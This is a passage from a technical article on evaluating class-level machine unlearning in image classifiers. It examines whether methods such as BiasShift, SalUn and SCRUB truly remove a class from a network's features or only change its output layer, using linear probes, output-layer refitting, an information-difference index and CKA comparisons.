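| Attack success | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-Mean | at least 96.15 | 96.00 | 96.09 |
| Average gap | 0.03 or more | 0.04 | 0 |

The blocked model has the highest H-Mean of the three. Its score is higher than DELETE's because DELETE uses the blocked model as its teacher, and DELETE's copy is slightly less accurate on the other classes.

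MIA-NN might expose the blocked model, since training towards blocked outputs made only about half as many automobiles look like trucks as retraining did. But the attack tests only the outputs, so a model with a better-adjusted last layer could pass it without any change to the features beneath that layer.

*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a practical version of blocking called BiasShift. It subtracts a constant from the forgotten class's bias, the fixed term in its logit, and changes nothing else. With a constant of 15, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.20% to zero in forget test accuracy, while its retain test accuracy rose from 95.53% to 96.14%. The change took 0.018 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for retraining.

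BiasShift was more accurate on the other nine classes than the retrained model (95.67%) or any of the seven published methods in the comparison. Its H-Mean, calculated from these accuracies, is 94.65, compared with 94.42 for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, BiasShift also reduced forget accuracy to zero without lowering retain accuracy. Zheng and colleagues present BiasShift as a warning about the metrics and do not recommend it for protecting privacy.

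### When blocking the label is enough

Blocking a label is reasonable if the only aim is to stop the classifier from predicting it. For example, a shop that no longer stocks a product may just want its classifier to stop suggesting it. Blocking the label does exactly this, does not lower accuracy on the other classes, and is easy to undo if the product returns.

An erasure request requires more than blocking the class at the output layer, because the person wants the company to remove what the model learned from their photographs. The photographs still influence every feature the network computes, and anyone with the weights can remove the block or train a new output layer. The risk is greatest for models the public can download, but a company that offers the features as a service would also expose the information they contain.

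In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between requests to disable a model's use of some knowledge and requests to protect privacy. They point out that editing the final layer could be enough if the model's use of the knowledge were all that mattered.

### Why unlearning methods favour the last layer

Most unlearning methods train on a loss calculated from the model's outputs, and changing the last layer is the most direct way to change those outputs. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* uses neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, to explain how forgetting can be confined to that layer. In neural collapse, the features of each class gather around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. The class's logit is therefore high for its own images.

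The paper analyses gradient ascent on the forgotten class combined with ordinary training on the others. If the features stay fixed, the best weights for the forgotten class k are

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k

where μ_k is the class's average feature vector, measured from the overall mean, and γ is between 0 and 1. The weights now point directly away from the class's own features, while the weights of the other classes turn slightly towards them. The model gives every forgotten training image a different label, although the images still form a tight cluster.

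The proof assumes fixed features, so it shows that changing the last layer is enough, but doesn't show that real methods change only that layer. But measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation. After unlearning, the weights and average features stay closely aligned for the remaining classes but not for the forgotten one.

The same paper then tested seven methods with only the last layer trainable, removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn. All seven reduced forget test accuracy to 0.01% or less. Six also kept more accuracy on the remaining classes than when they trained the whole network. SCRUB's retain test accuracy, for example, rose from 91.37% to 93.12%. Fine-tuning lost about a percentage point of retain accuracy, but it now forgot the class completely, whereas training the whole network had left forget accuracy at 47.67%.

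Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, trained only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to copy a blocked model, leaving the ResNet's features unchanged. This took 6.2 seconds, while the five published methods they compared it with took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. The resulting model came closer than any of the five methods to the retrained model's membership-inference result, and ranked second on a measure of how far the output probabilities differed from the retrained model's.

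### What the biases reveal

BiasShift leaves an obvious trace, because the forgotten class's bias is far below all the others. Anyone who can read the last layer can tell which class the company removed. Zheng and colleagues propose several scores for this, including the Bias Stability Coefficient (BSC) and the Minimal Bias Score (MBS):

BSC = 1 / (1 + |mean forgotten bias − mean remaining bias|)

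MBS = σ(lowest forgotten bias − lowest remaining bias)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and both scores usually appear as percentages. An MBS below 50% means a forgotten class has the lowest bias. If BiasShift puts the forgotten class's bias 15 below the others, BSC is about 6% and MBS is nearly zero.

A low bias does not prove that forgetting failed, because training without a class lowers its bias along with its logit. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining also left the forgotten classes with clearly lower biases than the rest. The target for these scores should therefore be the retrained model's value rather than 100%.

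A normal-looking bias does not prove that the features have changed, either. Zheng and colleagues developed two methods that keep the forgotten class's bias from falling too far, but both freeze the feature layers and train only the last layer. The forgetting is therefore harder to detect from the bias than with BiasShift, but the features retain just as much information about the class.

### Refitting the output layer

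A more direct test is to retrain the output layer on the network's existing features. Zhao and colleagues did this with the face-recognition model they used for GS-LoRA, a method that changes the earlier layers and keeps the output layer fixed. They compared GS-LoRA with only masking the output weights of the forgotten people. After each kind of forgetting, they froze the earlier layers and retrained the output layer on photographs of everyone, including the forgotten people.

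Accuracy on the forgotten people was originally about 74%. After masking, which Zhao and colleagues call "deceptive forgetting", retraining the output layer brought it back to about 70% within 20 epochs. After GS-LoRA, it recovered more slowly and reached only about 17%. That recovery also lowered accuracy on the remaining people.

The contrast is large, but the comparison lacks a model properly retrained without the forgotten people. An accuracy of 17% is well above chance, so the features after GS-LoRA still distinguish those people to some extent. A network that had never trained on them might do so too, and without that baseline the 17% could mean too little forgetting or too much.

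### Freezing the output layer during unlearning

In their frozen-layer experiment, Zhou and colleagues instead required each method to make the model forget by changing its features. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of the main experiment. None of the methods shown used the remaining data.

| Model | H-Mean, all layers trainable | H-Mean, last layer frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 96.09 | 96.05 |
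| DELETE | 96.00 | 96.21 |
| Random Label | 88.30 | 87.75 |
| Boundary Shrink | 88.35 | 84.98 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 89.20 | 84.84 |
| Bad Teacher | 82.42 | 76.57 |
| Boundary Expand | 80.66 | 32.23 |

Freezing the last layer degrades Boundary Expand most, as expected for a method that depends on training an extra output for the forgotten images. The resulting model still recognises 69.60% of the forgotten class's test images but only 39.13% of the others.

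Three of its figures may be copying errors, because Boundary Expand's two test accuracies and H-Mean in the main experiment are identical to Negative Gradient's in the frozen-layer experiment. The collapse is still evident from Boundary Expand's retain training accuracy, which also fell, from 90.74% to 32.02%.

A high score in this test shows that a method can forget by changing the features, but not that the new features lack information about the class. The feature layers could move all the automobile pictures together to where the old output layer labels them trucks, and a new output layer could still pick them out. Random Label, for example, loses almost nothing when the last layer is frozen, but a version of random relabelling does badly when researchers examine the features directly.

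### Linear probes and their baseline

A linear probe is a new linear output layer trained on a network's frozen features, using labelled images from every class, including the forgotten one. If the probe recognises new images of the forgotten class, the features still distinguish that class from the others. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* trained probes on ResNet-18 networks after removing one class. The results below are test accuracies on the forgotten class, averaged over ten choices of class for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100.

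| Model | CIFAR-10, own output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, own output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.98 | 94.02 | 74.40 | 75.00 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 77.35 | 0 | 85.20 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.57 | 0 | 77.80 |
| Random labels | 0 | 92.49 | 0 | 79.00 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.79 | 0.20 | 72.40 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0 | 67.09 | 0 | 67.20 |
| SVD | 0 | 61.80 | 0 | 67.00 |

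On CIFAR-10, the probe recovers almost all of the original accuracy after SalUn and random relabelling. But it also correctly classifies 77.35% of the forgotten class when applied to a model retrained without any images of that class. Features that distinguish trucks, ships and planes also help identify automobiles, and the probe learns the missing label from its own training images. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if it exceeds the same probe's accuracy on a retrained model.

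On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random relabelling score about 15 points above the retrained model, which is too high. SCRUB is close to a match at 2.6 points below it, and SVD is more than 15 points below.

This comparison fails on CIFAR-100 because the probe does better on the retrained model (85.20%) than on the original (75.00%). Even a blocked model, with every feature intact, would therefore appear to retain less information about the class than a model that never trained on it. One plausible reason is that the training images of the other classes form tight clusters, so the probe can assign most of the space between them to the new class. Consistent with this, the retrained model's accuracy on the remaining classes falls when the probe replaces its output layer, from 76.01% to 74.09% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.74% to 90.49% on CIFAR-10.

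A simpler readout separates the retrained model from SalUn more clearly on CIFAR-10. It averages the features of each class and assigns every test image to the class with the nearest average. The retrained model then scores 47.06% on the forgotten class, compared with 93.70% for SalUn and 93.99% for the original model.

The baseline also depends heavily on the network and the probe. Lee and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from All-CNN, a small convolutional network. A linear probe on the retrained network recognised 44.40% of the forgotten class's test images, compared with 83.81% after SalUn, 85.57% after Layer Attack Unlearning and 86.40% on the original network. Jeon and colleagues used ResNet-18 and trained the new output layer on 2% of the training set, about 1,000 images. The retrained model reached at most 41%, while SalUn, random relabelling and Bad Teacher all exceeded 82%.

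A probe accuracy of 60% would therefore be below the retrained model's in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* and well above it in the other two studies. But in all three, SalUn's CIFAR-10 features remain far more useful for recognising the forgotten class than a retrained model's.

For ten CIFAR-100 classes, Lee and colleagues report a retrained baseline of 87.80%, but the harmonic mean in the same row implies 57.80%. That network also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so its features may come partly from similar classes there.

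### Scoring below the retrained model

Lee and colleagues want the probe to recognise as little of the forgotten class as possible, even if the knowledge comes from other classes, so they do not treat the retrained model as the target for the features. Their method, ESC, finds the main directions along which the forgotten images' features vary and removes those directions from all features. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class falls to 8.23%, compared with 44.40% for the retrained network.

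This is a stricter goal than undoing the effect of the photographs. ESC achieves it by adding a step after the feature layers, which stay unchanged. Someone with the weights could remove that step and train a probe on the original features, so ESC is open to much the same objection as blocking a logit.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* also treats a probe accuracy below the retrained model's as an improvement. Its remedy fixes each class's output weights to the average features of that class, so a method cannot simply turn the weights away from those features. On CIFAR-10, three of the five methods modified in this way have a lower probe accuracy than retraining. However, without a probe, the modified models still have accuracies from 12.91% to 80.70% on the forgotten class, so none of them would pass the basic test of forget accuracy.

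### Measuring information at each layer

The Information Difference Index (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues builds the retrained baseline into the score. It uses mutual information, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. If I_ℓ is the mutual information at layer ℓ,

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I_ℓ(unlearned) − I_ℓ(retrained)] / Σ_ℓ [I_ℓ(original) − I_ℓ(retrained)]

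An IDI of 0 means that the unlearned model's features contain as much information about the class as a retrained model's, and 1 means as much as the original's. For example, if this information, summed over all layers, were 1.6 for the original model, 1.0 for the retrained model and 1.3 for the unlearned model, the IDI would be 0.5. A negative IDI means that unlearning removed more information than retraining would have.

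To estimate the information at one layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer and replace the later layers with untrained copies. They train these copies to turn the features z into a vector f(z) that matches the image's label y, which is either "forgotten" or "remaining". Each label also has a trainable vector, g(y). For a batch of K images, training maximises

(1/K) Σ_i log [ exp(f(z_i) · g(y_i)) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp(f(z_i) · g(y_j))) ]

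This quantity rises as each image's vector becomes a better match for its own label than for the other labels in the batch. Its highest value is the estimate, which is a lower bound on the true information. Poor training of the new layers would therefore make a network appear to have forgotten more than it has.

The table gives scores averaged over five trials, for one CIFAR-10 class with ResNet-18 and five ImageNet classes with the larger ResNet-50. Jeon and colleagues measured blocks of layers rather than every layer.

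| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |

A blocked model would score exactly 1, because its features are the original ones. SalUn scores close to 1 on CIFAR-10, although its accuracy on the forgotten training images is only 0.01%. Both the CIFAR-10 scores and the linear probes indicate that SCRUB's features resemble a retrained model's, while SalUn's and random relabelling's resemble the original's. The methods rank quite differently on ImageNet, so a method's score on one dataset is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

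COLA, the researchers' own method, pulls the remaining images of each class into tight clusters, so that the forgotten images collapse into them, and then fine-tunes the model. The researchers designed it to remove information from the features, so its low IDI partly shows that it works as intended.

Because the index adds signed differences, too much information at one layer can cancel too little at another. An IDI of zero therefore does not guarantee a match at every layer. The curves Jeon and colleagues use to calculate the index are more informative than the total.

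### Comparing whole representations

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compared features without training a new classifier. Their main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It runs the same images through two networks and, for each network, builds a table of how similar every pair of images is in its features. If K and L are the two tables, CKA is usually defined as

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

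HSIC measures how strongly two such tables vary together. CKA is 1 if both networks arrange the images in the same pattern, even if their features differ by a rotation.

Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After every method they tested, the features were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn produced features with low similarity to both, which suggests that these methods damaged the features instead of removing the chosen classes from them. For many methods, training only the last layer gave similar features and scores to training the whole network.

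These results support an output-layer shortcut, but greater similarity to the original model is weaker evidence than a probe, because the unlearned network starts from the original weights while the retrained one starts from random weights. The CKA between two retrained networks would show how much similarity to expect.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the features work as well as a retrained model's on other collections of images. They gave each test image the majority label of its five nearest neighbours and measured the gap in accuracy, G. Their feature score is

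AGR = (1 − G) × CKA with the retrained model

H-LR is the harmonic mean of AGR and AGL, where AGL is a product of four accuracy matches, much like Tug-of-War. A model that only blocks the class at its output layer has an AGL near 1, so its H-LR depends on how similar the original and retrained models' features already are. If its AGR were 0.8, its H-LR would be 0.89, a high score for a model whose features had not changed.

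The choice of classes to remove affects how serious this problem is. If researchers remove a few bird species at random, a retrained network can learn most of the same features from the remaining species. Kim and colleagues therefore added a test that removes the ImageNet classes most similar to the evaluation images, such as 100 classes related to a bird dataset. The original and retrained features should then differ more, which makes it easier to detect a method that changed only the last layer.
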